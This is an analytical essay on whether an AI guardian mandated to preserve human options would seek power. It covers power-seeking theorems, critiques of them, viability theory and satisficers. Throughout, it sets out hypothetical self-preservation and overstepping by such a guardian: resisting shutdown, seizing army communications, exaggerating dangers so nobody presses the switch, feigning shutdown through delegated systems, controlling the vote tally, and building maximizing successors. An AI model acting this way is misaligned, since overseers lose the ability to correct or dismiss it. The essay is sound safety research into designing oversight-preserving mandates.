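The broadest theorems require an agent that doesn't discount, and at γ = 0 moving left and moving right are equally likely to be optimal. This gives some reason to make a guardian short-sighted, but it doesn't show that a low γ is enough to prevent power-seeking.

The tie at γ = 0 comes from the layout of the example. Each of the three moves leads to exactly one next state, and with independent random rewards, each of those states is equally likely to be the best. If the right-hand side had a second passage with its own move from the junction, moving right would be optimal for half of all goals even at γ = 0. An agent that looks only one step ahead still prefers to have more options at that step.

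Even in the tie at γ = 0, two thirds of goals favour avoiding shutdown, because going to Off is best for only one goal in three. Under the paper's uniform distribution of rewards, an agent that maximizes its long-run average reward would choose Off for about 24 percent of goals, left for 29 percent and right for 47 percent. Shortening the horizon to γ = 0 raises the share of goals that accept shutdown from roughly a quarter to a third, which is an improvement but not enough to rely on.

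Whether a guardian with a stated goal seeks power depends on whether that power helps it reach the goal within its horizon. Suppose that γ is 0, the reward is one point for each option still open next year, and generals are planning a coup for the spring. Taking over the army's communications this winter would keep elections open next year, so the guardian does it, even though it places no value on the following decade. A superintelligence might gain control of a great deal within a single step. A short horizon therefore removes the reason for slow investments in power, such as a shipbuilding programme that yields results in year fifteen, but not the reason to take power that comes quickly.

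The theorems also don't match the ten-year horizon in the running case, because they all use geometric discounting. With γ at 0.9, 35 percent of the total weight still falls after the tenth year, and getting that below 1 percent takes a γ of about 0.63. A hard cutoff after ten years doesn't correspond to any value of γ, so none of the theorems covers it directly. The reasoning about POWER carries over easily (the loss from shutdown is still 1/6, and the loss from a one-year pause is 1/60), but that is a separate calculation about random goals.

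The lack of a general theorem about short-sighted agents tells us very little, because Turner and colleagues give sufficient conditions for power-seeking, and an agent can fail to meet them and still seek power. Showing that a horizon limit is safe would take a result in the other direction, which the theorems don't supply. One example would be a proof that, under this particular mandate, the guardian never loses anything within its window by letting humans switch it off.

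### From most goals to one mandate

The power-seeking theorems describe what holds for most permutations of a goal. People would choose a guardian's mandate carefully, probably after years of argument, so it is reasonable to ask how the theorems apply to it.

The simplest mandate gives one point for each of the three options that is open. Its orbit also contains rearrangements that assign the same points to arbitrary states of the world. One gives full marks when elections have ended and nobody can leave, and another does so for some odd combination of shipping volumes and ballot designs. If most of these favour the guardian staying switched on, that doesn't settle whether the original does. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a preprint on human override of AI systems, likewise argues that the theorems describe tendencies across a space of goals and don't establish facts about any fixed agent. Turner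 and colleagues do say that their results apply to individual reward functions, but they mean that in each reward function's orbit, most members favour the same outcome.

They also raise the objection themselves. With no prior information, they write, one should expect an arbitrary reward function to encourage power-seeking when the conditions hold, but there is prior information because designers usually try to specify a good reward function. Even so, they reply, it may be hard to find a member of the orbit that doesn't encourage the bad kind of power-seeking.

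That reply is a convincing warning, but it can't serve as an estimate. Heitzig and Potham chose their objective with great care, and it still gave their robot reason to disable a button. Careful choice can even make things worse, because a maximizing mandate singles out worlds rich in human options, and a guardian usually needs resources to produce them. Such a mandate may therefore favour power more strongly than a typical scrambled goal would. The theorems can't show whether it does, because they count every member of an orbit equally.

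### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad (2026) makes the most developed case against drawing conclusions from these theorems in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He separates three claims that people tend to treat as one. The first is that power would raise the chances of achieving a wide range of goals. The second is that a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue it. The third is stronger, and arguments about existential risk need it: agents would pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded.

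Thorstad notes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. An argument that an AI would disempower humanity has to show both that the AI would find power useful and that it would care too little about everything it destroyed to gain that power.

In the model, the reward function already contains everything the agent cares about. If robbing the bank gives the highest total after counting fairness and the law, an optimal agent robs it. The dispute is therefore about which reward functions real systems will have. If the guardian's mandate is taken literally, its reward function contains three options and nothing about fairness. A guardian that also had ordinary scruples would be much safer, but that added safety would come from the scruples, which would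 also help under a maximizing mandate.

Thorstad also objects that the theorems concern agents that avoid shutdown, whereas the risk argument needs agents that set out to disempower people. An AI that resists shutdown so that it can keep saving whales is compatible with every theorem in the paper. Citing the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, he adds that disempowering humans might even reduce an agent's options by leaving it with fewer agents to interact with.

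This is a good objection to using the theorems as evidence of catastrophe, but it has less force in the case of a guardian, which starts out with enormous authority and doesn't have to seize it. Resisting shutdown is itself the worry with a guardian, because it would be entrenchment even if the guardian used its position only to keep spaceports running.

He then challenges the counting argument with a thought experiment. He replaces Off with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can enter but never leave, where it can move freely among harmless activities such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything in the left and right rooms, so by Turner and colleagues' proposition most reward functions favour going there. Either we could make AI systems safe by telling them about Dreamland, or a sensible agent would notice that all its states are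 much the same, in which case counting states was never a good guide to what an agent would do.

A defender of the theorems can answer that the count should include only differences that plausibly matter to an agent's goals. The outside world has far more of these than a sheep-counting machine, which has hardly any. This seems right, and it preserves the conclusion about shutdown for many goals. But someone then has to specify which differences matter, and that requires a substantive assumption about the agent's goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' panel of seven idle switches raised the same problem for empowerment.

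Thorstad's last objection is that scrambled versions of an agent's goals have no influence on its behaviour. He imagines an agent that assigns 3 points to Off, 2 to each of the left-hand rooms, 1 to each of the right-hand rooms and 0 to the other states. Most rearrangements of those numbers would have the agent stay on, but it acts on its own values and shuts itself down. A direct count confirms the claim about rearrangements. For an agent that goes by its long-run average score, Off is best or tied for best in only 470 of the 1,680 distinct arrangements.

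Thorstad doubts that the agent could easily have ended up with one of the other versions, which is the natural reason to think the count is relevant. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, and it isn't plausible that he could easily have had the two numbers the other way round. Adding blackmail and murder to his options multiplies the bad rearrangements but doesn't make him any more likely to have one of them. Similarly, a superintelligence with a decent capacity for moral learning, trained on reasonable though imperfect data, should end up with better values than a random draw would give it.

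That seems correct, and it means the fraction of an orbit that favours power isn't the probability that a real system will, but it doesn't show that the probability is low. Thorstad also offers evidence that current systems understand morality. He asked GPT-4o to imagine itself as a superintelligence curing cancer as fast as possible, and it refused to consider giving everyone tumours for research. The refusal shows that the model can recognize a monstrous plan when someone describes it, but entrenchment would rarely look monstrous. A guardian that quietly becomes the only system able to run the power grid might have good reasons at every stage, and a decent moral education doesn't obviously rule that out.

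The result for every discount factor does not apply to the eight-state world, because it requires a step-by-step match that the passages break. Thorstad overstates the theorems' reach here when he takes this result to show that most reward functions in that world avoid Off, however short the agent's horizon. The seven-to-six vote is a counterexample to that claim.

Turner later had doubts too, for a different reason. In May 2023 he added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, the informal explainer of the theorems, calling it correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment". He thought it gave an unrealistic picture of what reward does in training, because a system trained with a certain reward doesn't necessarily adopt that reward as its goal. This adds a second gap for a guardian, since even if a mandate passed every test on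 paper, the results would apply only to an agent that has the mandate as its goal, and training might produce an agent with a different goal.

### When near-absolute power is on offer

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the idea that power attracts agents with almost any goal. He drops the discounted rewards and uses finite decision trees, in which an agent's choices and chance events lead to one of a fixed set of outcomes. The agent cares only about the final outcome and maximizes expected utility. A "random agent" has utilities drawn so that no outcome is special in advance, nothing is ruled out, and the utilities aren't all equal.

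An agent's power in this setting is the range of probability distributions over outcomes that it can bring about. If one position offers everything another does and something more, a random agent is strictly more likely to choose it. If the position expands the range in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it and will even take some risk to get it. For example, if the agent expects a value of 0.6 from its present position, 0.9 from the stronger one and 0 from a failed attempt, it should make the attempt whenever the chance of failure is below one in three. With a little idealization, survival also offers everything that dying does and more, since a surviving agent could always do nothing and get what it would have got by dying.

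Real choices usually give up some possibilities to gain others, and then it can be impossible to say in general which option gives more power. Tarsney proves that no ranking of positions by power can predict random agents' choices in every case. Which of two abilities counts as more power can depend on what the agent wants. For example, an agent facing ten possible outcomes might have to choose between two abilities. The first lets it rule out any single outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of any single outcome to 1/4, with 1/12 for each of the rest. An agent that likes every outcome except one should take the first, which makes its chance of an outcome it likes 1 instead of 11/12. An agent that likes only one outcome should take the second, which makes that chance 1/4 instead of 1/9.

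A guardian whose job is to prevent a few specific losses resembles the agent with one disaster to avoid, and would value the power to block things. A guardian that must find the best possible world for human options is closer to the agent with one favourite outcome. Both may seek power, but they have reason to seek different kinds.

The incompleteness matters much less when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. Whatever its goal, an expected-utility maximizer of the kind Tarsney describes can't do better than absolute power, and near-absolute power is nearly as good, so its behavior is easier to predict. In a world of many rivals, where even the strongest can't hope to dominate, we can predict relatively little about what an agent will do from the fact that power is generally useful. The guardian's wide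 authority puts it much closer to the first case.

A horizon limit does not by itself weaken this result. The final outcomes in Tarsney's trees can be states of the world in ten years or in a million. If a guardian with a ten-year horizon could gain near-absolute power in its second year and use it for the remaining eight, the argument applies in full.

Tarsney doesn't claim that real AI systems will have anything like random goals, and he accepts that their values might predictably turn them against seeking power. He also notes that an agent may decline power if it already expects a very good outcome or if the drawbacks of seeking power are too great. And power in his sense doesn't have to leave anyone else with less. If a group of friends ordering pizza would all go along with whatever toppings anyone suggested, each of them has absolute power over the pizza. The guardian is unlikely to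 be in that position, since people who want to switch it off and a guardian that wants to stay on can't both get their way.

The strongest protection a deliberately chosen mandate could offer is to make the guardian's own power part of the outcome, which random goals almost never do. Suppose the mandate gives full marks only if, at the end, humans can remove the guardian whether it agrees or not. Near-absolute power would still help the guardian reach that outcome, but it would fail the mandate if it kept that power, because humans can't remove a guardian that is able to stop them. A mandate that requires only a working off switch is much weaker, because a guardian with complete control could leave the switch connected, decide each time whether to obey it, and score full marks for as long as nobody pressed it.

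## A guaranteed floor of specified options

A floor mandate, unlike a maximizing one, gives the guardian no credit for going above the stated level. Whoever writes it has to say which options the guardian must protect, for whom, how attainable they must be, how confident the guardian must be of keeping them that attainable, and for how long. For every option i on the list and every year t that the mandate covers,

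Pr(aᵢ(t) ≥ ℓᵢ) ≥ β

where aᵢ(t) is the chance that people entitled to the option succeed if they try to use it in year t, ℓᵢ is the lowest acceptable value of that chance, and β is the required confidence. In the running case, ℓ is 99 percent for all three options, β is 95 percent, and the mandate covers every year with no end date. The remaining blanks differ by option.

| Option | For whom | What counts as success |
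|---|---|---|
| Replace governments | Adult citizens, counted separately in each country | The winners of an election, held at least every five years, take office |
| Leave and settle elsewhere | Anyone who applies, up to 8 million people a year | A berth within a year, and a place that accepts the applicant |
| Switch the guardian off | Any majority of the world's national parliaments | The guardian stops within a day and stays off until parliaments restart it |

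The 99 percent is the share of people applying to emigrate in a given year who must succeed. The other one percent may fail because a ship breaks down or the paperwork goes missing. The 95 percent is how confident the guardian must be that this rate will be met, since a coup, for example, could close the ports. This confidence is required for each year separately, which is much less strict than requiring it for a whole century at once.

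Small changes in wording can greatly affect whom the guarantee protects. Because the 99 percent success rate is measured across all applicants, the guardian could neglect a poor island whose people always fail, as long as they made up less than one percent of applicants. Promising every individual a 99 percent chance would protect the islanders, but it would also cover people too ill to survive a launch, and the guardian might spend enormous sums on them.

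### When the guardian can keep the floor

The level alone doesn't determine how much power the guardian needs. Viability theory, which the mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin developed, deals with systems that must stay within limits. *From lakes and glades to viability algorithms* (2017) defines the *viability kernel* of a constraint as the set of starting states from which some course of action keeps the constraint satisfied forever.

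Suppose that keeping emigration at its level takes 50 ships. A tenth of the fleet wears out each year, and each shipyard builds one ship a year. The guardian has three yards and can open one more each year, so

ships next year = 0.9 × ships now + yards now

| Ships at the start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 49.8 | 48.8 | 48.9 | 50.0 |
| 53 | 50.7 | 49.6 | 49.7 | 50.7 |
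| 54 | 51.6 | 50.4 | 50.4 | 51.4 |

All three fleets meet the floor at the start, but only the fleet of 54 is in the kernel. With 53 ships, the guardian meets the floor this year and next, then misses it even if it opens yards as fast as it can. *Beyond Basins of Attraction* (2018) describes such states, in which a system can avoid failing at the next step but will eventually fail whatever it does.

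That paper finds the kernel by elimination. It starts with every state that satisfies the constraint and removes those from which every action breaks it at the next step. It then repeats this, counting removed states as failures, until a pass removes nothing. With three yards, the first pass removes fleets of 52 or fewer ships and the second removes fleets of 53. The states left after k passes are those from which the guardian can hold the floor for k more years. *Ecosystem Viable Yields* (2011) calls this set the viability kernel until time k. A one-year mandate would therefore accept a fleet of 53.

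A guardian inside the kernel may still have to expand. With 54 ships and three yards, for example, it has to open two more yards. Five yards replace exactly the five ships that a fleet of 50 loses each year, so the floor then requires no further expansion. Whether the guardian would stop there depends on how it makes decisions.

If the guardian couldn't open any new yards, the kernel would be empty, because even a fleet of 100 would drop below 50 in the twelfth year. For a bounded system with an empty kernel, *The method of characteristics revisited. A viability approach* identifies a "viability core", the states from which the system can stay within its limits longest. A mandate could require the guardian to aim for those states when it can't keep the floor forever.

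*Collective management of environmental commons with multiple usages* (2021) applies the theory to a lake that has to stay clear and nearby farms that have to stay in business. Outside the kernel, even the most severe control can't keep both conditions met. The paper gives three remedies: relax the constraints, allow more effective controls, or change how the system works. With 53 ships, humans could accept a floor of 49, let the guardian open two yards a year, or find a way to make ships last longer. A guardian that can't lower its own floor can use only the last two remedies, and allowing more effective controls means giving it more power.

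A floor therefore limits the goal but not the means. Other people's actions also affect the kernel. If a hostile army doubles in size, a guard that was adequate last year may be too small this year, and the guardian will need more force to keep the same promise.

The power a guardian needs also depends on how certain it must be of maintaining the floor. *Stochastic viability and dynamic programming* (2010) defines a kernel of starting states from which some strategy satisfies the constraint over the whole period with probability at least β. *Robust Viability Analysis of a Controlled Epidemiological Model* (2017) uses a stricter kernel, in which a single strategy must work in every scenario the model allows. If there are only countably many scenarios and each has a positive probability, the two kernels coincide when β is 100 percent. A guardian held to that standard would have to withstand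 every coup, plague and breakdown in its model, however unlikely. It could justify almost any precaution, so requiring certainty can give it grounds to keep seeking more power even when the floor is modest.

The ships example also assumes that the world already meets the floor. Millions of people live under governments they can't vote out, so a floor covering every country would be unmet on the mandate's first day. The relevant set would then be the *capture basin*, the states from which the guardian can reach a target it hasn't yet met. In practice, the guardian would have orders to overthrow governments. If the designers don't want that, the mandate should protect elections only where people already have them and leave the rest to human politics.

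### Requiring that human power never fall

Instead of listing options, designers could use Heitzig and Potham's measure to set a floor under human power in general, requiring that it never decrease or that it never fall below its starting value. Heitzig and Potham warn that this might make the problem infeasible. If a disaster is going to reduce human power whatever the AI does, every action breaks the rule, and the rule gives the AI no way to choose among them.

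Their appendix gives a more forgiving version. An action is permissible if the future it leads to is, in expectation, at least as good as one in which human power stays at its present level forever. Because the comparison is always with the present, the standard changes over time. If people gain power, the guardian has to preserve the gain. If an unforeseeable disaster takes some away, the lower level becomes the new standard, and the guardian has no duty to restore what people lost.

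This version also allows gambles. With the measure's two parameters for aversion to inequality, ξ and η, both set to 1, the formula would let the guardian take an action that has a one-in-three chance of permanently halving everyone's attainable goals and otherwise doubles them. Higher settings greatly reduce the permitted risk but still allow some if the possible gain is large enough. Like the measure, the constraint is neutral between goals, so new settlements can still make up for the loss of elections unless a floor specifically protects elections.

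### The safe minimum standard

Conservation economists have dealt with the cost of floors for decades. S. V. Ciriacy-Wantrup observed that some living resources have a critical zone. *Conceptual Economic Issues in Conserving the California Condor* (Bishop, 1972) explains that a species enters that zone when preventing its extinction becomes physically impossible or exceedingly expensive. The *safe minimum standard* is to keep the species out of that zone. This is close to staying inside a viability kernel, except that the standard also rules out states from which rescue is possible but ruinously expensive.

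The standard doesn't require keeping as many condors as possible. In *The Economics of Endangered Species*, Bishop (1977) reports Ciriacy-Wantrup's view that meeting it is usually cheap, because a remnant population is enough to prevent extinction. That holds if people act early and human activity is the threat. If the threat is natural, the cost may be large.

The original argument for the standard, taken from game theory, was that if nobody knows the probabilities, society should choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. Bishop found this rule too conservative. If the worst possible loss from extinction were $300 million, society would have to pay up to $299,999,999 to prevent it, however unlikely the loss. The rule also assumes that people know the possible losses, which they don't. Bishop preferred to compare the standard to fire insurance, which people buy when it is cheap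 and do without when it isn't. The safe minimum standard therefore applies unless its cost is unacceptably large.

For the condor, with only about 50 birds left, Bishop put the cost at less than $3 million a year, most of it from leaving oil in the ground. He compared this with about one percent of what Americans spent on chewing gum. He did not say whether that was too much, because he thought society should decide, not economists.

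A floor mandate needs a similar exception, and Bishop's division of labour suits it well. The guardian should report how much money and what powers it needs to maintain the floor, and humans should decide whether to grant them. If the guardian made that decision, it could excuse itself from any promise that became inconvenient, including the promise to let humans switch it off. The report should include powers because raising the success rate for elections from 99 to 99.9 percent, for example, might add very little to taxes but still require the guardian to read every officer's mail.

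Bishop also acknowledges that the standard considers one species at a time, and that the total cost of saving many species could be a problem. A growing list of guaranteed options can create a similar problem. Each new option may seem to require little extra authority, but a guardian with 300 floors to defend would probably need far more authority than one with three.

### How much is enough

Philosophers have debated floors under the name of sufficiency. Harry Frankfurt, in *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987), argued that what matters morally is whether each person has enough, rather than whether everyone has the same. Widerquist (2010), in *How the Sufficiency Minimum Becomes a Social Maximum*, replies that this doctrine can demand far more than it seems to. He targets versions that give no weight to small benefits above the threshold when the alternative is to relieve suffering below it.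 On these versions, because rare diseases and accidents will always push some people below any threshold, society would have to spend all its discretionary resources on harder and harder cases, and nobody could consume anything above the minimum.

The objection applies directly to a floor that promises every individual a 99 percent chance of emigrating. It has less force against the running example, where one applicant in a hundred may fail, but that version allows the guardian to abandon the islanders. One compromise is to set a success rate for each region and a spending limit for each case. Some people would still be unable to emigrate, but humans would have chosen the limit in advance.

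Widerquist's argument also applies to options above the floor. Suppose people can choose among 1,000 settlements, and closing 999 of them would make the last one slightly easier to defend. A literal floor mandate requires the closures if the guardian needs that improvement to reach 95 percent confidence, and allows them even if it doesn't. After the closures, emigration is still 99 percent attainable, even though people have lost nearly every place they might have wanted to go.

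The philosopher Paula Casal separates two claims in sufficiency views. The positive claim is that it matters for people to have enough, and the negative claim is that what happens above that point raises no further questions of distributive justice. *Why not More Equality?* considers a more modest view, which focuses on insufficiency and leaves open whether inequalities above the threshold matter.

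Agnosticism is the better model for a guardian. The case for an option-preservation mandate rests on ignorance about values, so its designers have no grounds for declaring the 999 settlements worthless. They may simply not want an AI to manage those settlements. Under an agnostic mandate, the guardian could not reduce options above the floor without human consent. It would not have to prevent every loss, so the mandate avoids the infeasibility that Heitzig and Potham warn about. Requiring consent would make the guardian slower in an emergency, which seems a reasonable tradeoff.

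### Lists that age and options that collide

Bishop's explanation of why nobody can name in advance which species will be valuable applies equally well to options. Resources, in a phrase he quotes, "are not, they become." The bison supplied the Plains Indians with food, shelter and clothing. A century later, people valued it for its beauty and as breeding stock for cattle. Some American states paid bounties for killing horseshoe crabs, which later proved useful for detecting bacterial toxins.

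A listed option can also lose its value while remaining formally available. People may still be able to replace their governments every five years, but this would give them very little control if companies or machines made most of the important decisions. Humans will therefore have to be able to amend the list. That power needs protection as well, because whoever controls the amendments controls the guardian. A temporary majority could also delete the right to emigrate just before people needed it. Requiring two votes several years apart would reduce this risk, but it would also leave an outdated list in force for longer.

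Options can also conflict even when each is easy to protect alone. Farmers could keep the lake clear by giving up fertilizer, or keep their profits by ignoring the lake, but from some starting states they can't keep both the clear lake and the profits for long. The kernel for two constraints together can be much smaller than the overlap between their separate kernels. The mandate therefore needs to rank the options for cases in which the guardian can't keep them all. Otherwise the guardian has to choose a ranking itself, which it wasn't asked to do.

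Conflicts between groups are harder because the same guaranteed option is at stake for both sides. Suppose a majority votes in a fair election to take away a minority's right to vote. If the guardian lets the result stand, the minority loses its power to replace the government, but if it intervenes, the majority's choice of government no longer fully counts. The wording in the running case, "adult citizens", favours intervention unless the new government first takes away the minority's citizenship. A careful mandate would fix the membership of the protected group when the guardian takes office and add people born later, so that no government could shrink the group by decree.

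Groups can also compete for the same option. A valley might have room for only one group, while any of ten could settle it if the others didn't try. If the guardian tests each group's chances separately, it will report ten open options. The floor has to measure success assuming that everyone likely to try does so in the same year.

### Putting dismissal on the list

If the list included only elections and emigration, the guardian could treat its own survival as a means of protecting them. If elections would be less secure without the guardian, the floor would give it a reason to disable the off switch. Adding dismissal to the list makes disabling the switch a breach. This is an advantage over Heitzig and Potham's maximizing objective, under which the robot gives up a button when its help is worth enough to the human. Under a floor mandate, no amount of help makes up for a missing switch,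 provided that dismissal has the highest priority.

The advantage depends on which years the mandate covers. In the running case it has no end date, so years after a shutdown count too. Suppose the guardian expects a 20 percent chance in each of those years that elections would fall below their level, when the mandate allows only 5 percent. The guardian can keep the switch working and the elections secure as long as nobody uses the switch, so it has reason to make sure that nobody wants to. It could praise its own record, exaggerate the danger of a coup or let people forget how to run a port. None of this changes the 99 percent figure, which measures only the chance that an attempt to shut the guardian down would succeed.

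Designers could judge the guardian only on the years it holds office. That would remove this reason to discourage dismissal, but also the guardian's reason to leave the world in good order when it goes. A guardian about to miss its floor might try to get itself dismissed, since later failures would not count against it.

The guardian could also satisfy the item in form only. It might shut down its main computers but leave thousands of delegated systems carrying out its plans. It might control the tally of parliaments that had voted. It might pass every annual test because it didn't mind being tested, then resist the one shutdown it thought was a mistake. The entry in the table should therefore require that dismissal work even when the guardian opposes it, cover every system acting on its behalf, and give the count to people who don't depend on the guardian's data. Drills would catch broken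 equipment, but they can't show how the guardian would respond to a dismissal it wanted to prevent.

A better safeguard is to make the other floors hold without the guardian. Heitzig and Potham suggest that the robot plan for its own breakdown. A floor mandate could make this a requirement by specifying that the world must always be in a state from which humans alone could keep elections and emigration at their required levels. In the shipping example, 54 ships and three yards would no longer be enough, because without the guardian to open new yards the fleet would fall below 50 in the second year. Fifty ships and five yards that people can run themselves would meet the requirement.

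This requirement gives the guardian a reason to build up human capacity and hand it over. The guardian may need more power at first, since it has to reach five yards before it can safely leave, and humans should expect it to ask for that power. The requirement may also be impossible to meet. If people could protect their elections without help, they might not have wanted a guardian. If they can't, no wording of the requirement will let them dismiss the guardian and keep the other floors as well.

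## Whether an agent that settles for enough still seeks power

A floor mandate sets a standard for the guardian to meet, but several plans may meet it, and the mandate includes no rule for choosing among them. Suppose the guardian is deciding how to protect next year's elections and needs 95 percent confidence that the floor will hold.

| Plan | Chance that the floor holds | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
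| Leave security to the police | 90% | None |
| Guard the polling stations | 96% | None that last |
| Also run every army's communications | 99.9% | No army can act without the guardian |
| Also read all private messages | 99.99% | Nobody can organize in secret |

### Three rules that sound like "enough"

Under a *maximizing rule*, the guardian picks the plan most likely to keep the floor. Under a *threshold rule*, it accepts any plan with at least a 95 percent chance of doing so, which makes it a satisficer. Under a *range rule*, it accepts only plans whose chance falls between two limits, such as 95 and 97 percent.

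The maximizing rule has the guardian read everyone's messages. This raises the probability of success only from 99.9 to 99.99 percent, but privacy isn't one of the three options, so the rule gives no weight to losing it and any gain is enough to justify the reading. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Armstrong (2011) describes a similar agent, whose utility stops rising after a certain number of paperclips. It doesn't make more of them, but it may obsessively count the ones it has.

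Designers could penalize side effects, but this protects only the things they remember to include. Suppose keeping the floor earns a million points and closing a settlement loses one. Raising the probability of keeping the floor by 0.0009 is then worth 900 points, so the guardian would close 899 settlements to do it, but not 901.

The threshold rule allows the guardian to read everyone's messages but doesn't require it, since guarding the polling stations also meets the threshold. A commenter on Armstrong's post pointed out that a satisficer isn't well defined until someone specifies how it chooses between two ways to reach its goal.

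The range rule rightly selects the polling-station plan here, but for a poor reason. Its upper limit penalizes safe elections rather than intrusive methods. If politics calmed down and elections became 99 percent safe without any help, a guardian following this rule would have to make them less safe. The upper limit would be better placed on what the guardian controls, such as the number of armies whose communications it may run.

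### Choosing at random among acceptable outcomes

The 2021 power-seeking theorems covered agents that always choose the best plan. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces that requirement with a much weaker one, retargetability. A decision procedure is *retargetable* from a set of outcomes A to a set B if some fixed swap of its settings turns every case where it favours A into a case where it favours B. This excludes agents that do the same thing whatever their goal, but includes many that choose by utility, because swapping the utilities of two outcomes also swaps how the agent treats them.

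Their smallest example is a game of Pac-Man that ends with the player caught by the ghost, surviving with a cherry, or surviving with an apple. The endings are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order, which gives six possible goals. A satisficer with a threshold of 3 picks at random among the endings worth at least 3. The table below shows the chance that the player survives under four rules. Turner and Tadepalli work out the maximizer and satisficer rows, and the other two rows apply the same method to different rules. Under all four, the chance depends only on how much being caught is worth, which is 10, 5 or 0 in two of the six goals each.

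| Rule | Ghost worth 0 | Ghost worth 5 | Ghost worth 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizer | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Satisficer: random choice among endings worth at least 3 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Range rule: an ending worth between 3 and 7 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Satisficer that accepts the ghost if it is worth at least 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |

The ordinary satisficer is more likely to survive than not in two of the six orderings. The chances are even in the other four, and survival is never the less likely result. Its average chance of survival is two thirds, the same as the maximizer's. (A caption in the paper claims that survival is strictly more likely in two thirds of the orderings for every rule shown, but the satisficer's own figures give one third.)

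The average stays at two thirds for any threshold up to 10. Each ending takes each utility equally often across the six orderings, so on average the agent is equally likely to choose any of the three endings, and two of them require survival. If 99 of 100 endings required the agent to stay switched on, a satisficer of this kind would stay on 99 percent of the time on average, however low its threshold.

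The threshold does affect how closely the agent follows any particular goal, so settling for enough makes a badly chosen goal less dangerous but a well-chosen one less reliable. If shutdown is acceptable but not the best ending, a maximizer never accepts it, while the satisficer accepts it half the time. If the designers have made shutdown the best ending, the maximizer always accepts it, but the satisficer still does so only half the time.

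Turner and Tadepalli prove a general version. Suppose B contains n copies of A, meaning that relabelling outcomes can turn A into n different parts of B without changing the overall set of choices. Then among all the rearrangements of any goal (its orbit), those that make B more likely than A outnumber those that make A more likely than B by at least n to one. This holds for any procedure that depends only on the expected utilities of the available choices, even one that always picks the worst. It also holds for the range rule if the agent picks at random among the plans inside the range.

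The result shows that a modest threshold isn't enough to remove the tendency to seek power. As with the earlier theorems, though, these proportions aren't the probabilities that a mandate people chose with care would produce that tendency.

### What the agent does by default

The result for satisficers depends on the assumption that the agent picks uniformly at random among satisfactory *outcomes*. Turner and Tadepalli compare picking random actions to turning a steering wheel at random instead of driving to a random destination. A Pac-Man player who presses buttons at random soon runs into a ghost, but one who picks a random final screen and knows how to reach it will usually have to survive for a long time first.

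They develop the point with *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player has to leave the first room to find most of the treasure. Far more screens are possible outside that room than inside, so an agent that picks a final screen at random and can reach it will usually leave. DQN, an early deep-learning algorithm, explored too poorly to get out of the room under any of the reward schemes they consider, so changing its reward couldn't retarget it to leave. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better algorithms will be more retargetable because they can reach more outcomes. If so, weak satisficers may look harmless only because they can't carry out most of the plans they would accept, a limitation that a superintelligent guardian wouldn't have.

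A satisficer doesn't have to choose at random, however. The last row of the table shows one that accepts the ghost whenever that ending is good enough. Its average chance of survival falls to one third, because the ghost is worth at least 3 in four of the six orderings. The theorem doesn't apply to this agent, because its choice depends on which ending is the ghost as well as on what each ending is worth. Giving a satisficer a default ending can therefore reverse the tendency without changing the threshold.

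The obvious default for a guardian is to do nothing if that is good enough. In the election example it isn't, because leaving security to the police gives only 90 percent. Someone would then have to rank the other plans by intrusiveness, and the guardian could take the least intrusive one that reaches 95 percent, which would be guarding the polling stations. This seems a much better rule than choosing at random, but the guardian would now be minimizing intrusion as somebody has defined it. If the definition counted soldiers but not surveillance, the guardian would have reason to replace guards with wiretaps.

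"Doing nothing" is also ambiguous for a guardian that already runs the ports. It could mean carrying on as before, which would make the guardian's present authority the default. Handing control back to people is a safer default, provided they can run the ports without the guardian.

### Satisficers that build maximizers

A satisficer might also replace itself with something more dangerous. Armstrong observes that a maximizer of some utility U will, on average, achieve at least as much U as a satisficer would in its place. So if a self-improving satisficer has a complicated plan that reaches its threshold, it should also reach the threshold by turning itself into a maximizer and leaving the plan to its new self. Becoming a maximizer may be much easier than working out the plan. Armstrong concludes that, unless someone has carefully programmed a satisficer to avoid this, we should assume it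 is as likely to be dangerous as a maximizer.

The argument shows that rewriting itself would be acceptable to the satisficer, but not that the satisficer would prefer it. If the satisficer already expects to reach its threshold, staying as it is would be equally acceptable, so whether it rewrites itself depends on how it chooses among acceptable plans.

One commenter, BruceyB, gave an example in which the satisficer does have a positive reason to become a maximizer. Sally is on a game show and wants an expected prize of at least 9 paperclips. The host tosses a coin, and if she loses she gets 8. If she wins, he offers her 9, and if she refuses that, he offers her 10. Sally knows she will accept the 9, because it meets her target. Her expected prize is therefore ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5, which is too low. If she makes herself a maximizer before the toss, she will hold out for the 10, and her expected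 prize will be ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9, which meets her target.

Sally could avoid rewriting herself by choosing a whole strategy at the start and sticking to it, but in this game that strategy is the one a maximizer would choose. A guardian that reviews its plans every year is in Sally's position. If it foresees that it will settle for too little in later years to keep the floor overall, it has reason to make itself more demanding now.

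The guardian could also leave itself unchanged and build a separate maximizer. To reach its 95 percent target, for example, it might set up a system told to make elections as safe as possible. The guardian would then have done enough, but the new system would not stop at 95 percent. Requiring a working off switch for every system acting on the guardian's behalf would rule out some successors, but it would also give the guardian a reason to build a successor that maximizes the chance of keeping all the floors at once.

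### Disputes about what a satisficer is

Several commenters objected to Armstrong's definition. One pointed out that an agent that tries to push utility above a threshold is already a maximizer, because it maximizes a second utility that is 1 above the threshold and 0 below it. This is the maximizing rule from the election example. Armstrong meant an agent that accepts any plan with a high enough *expected* utility, which tends to become a maximizer rather than starting as one. He accepted that the disagreement was mostly about words.

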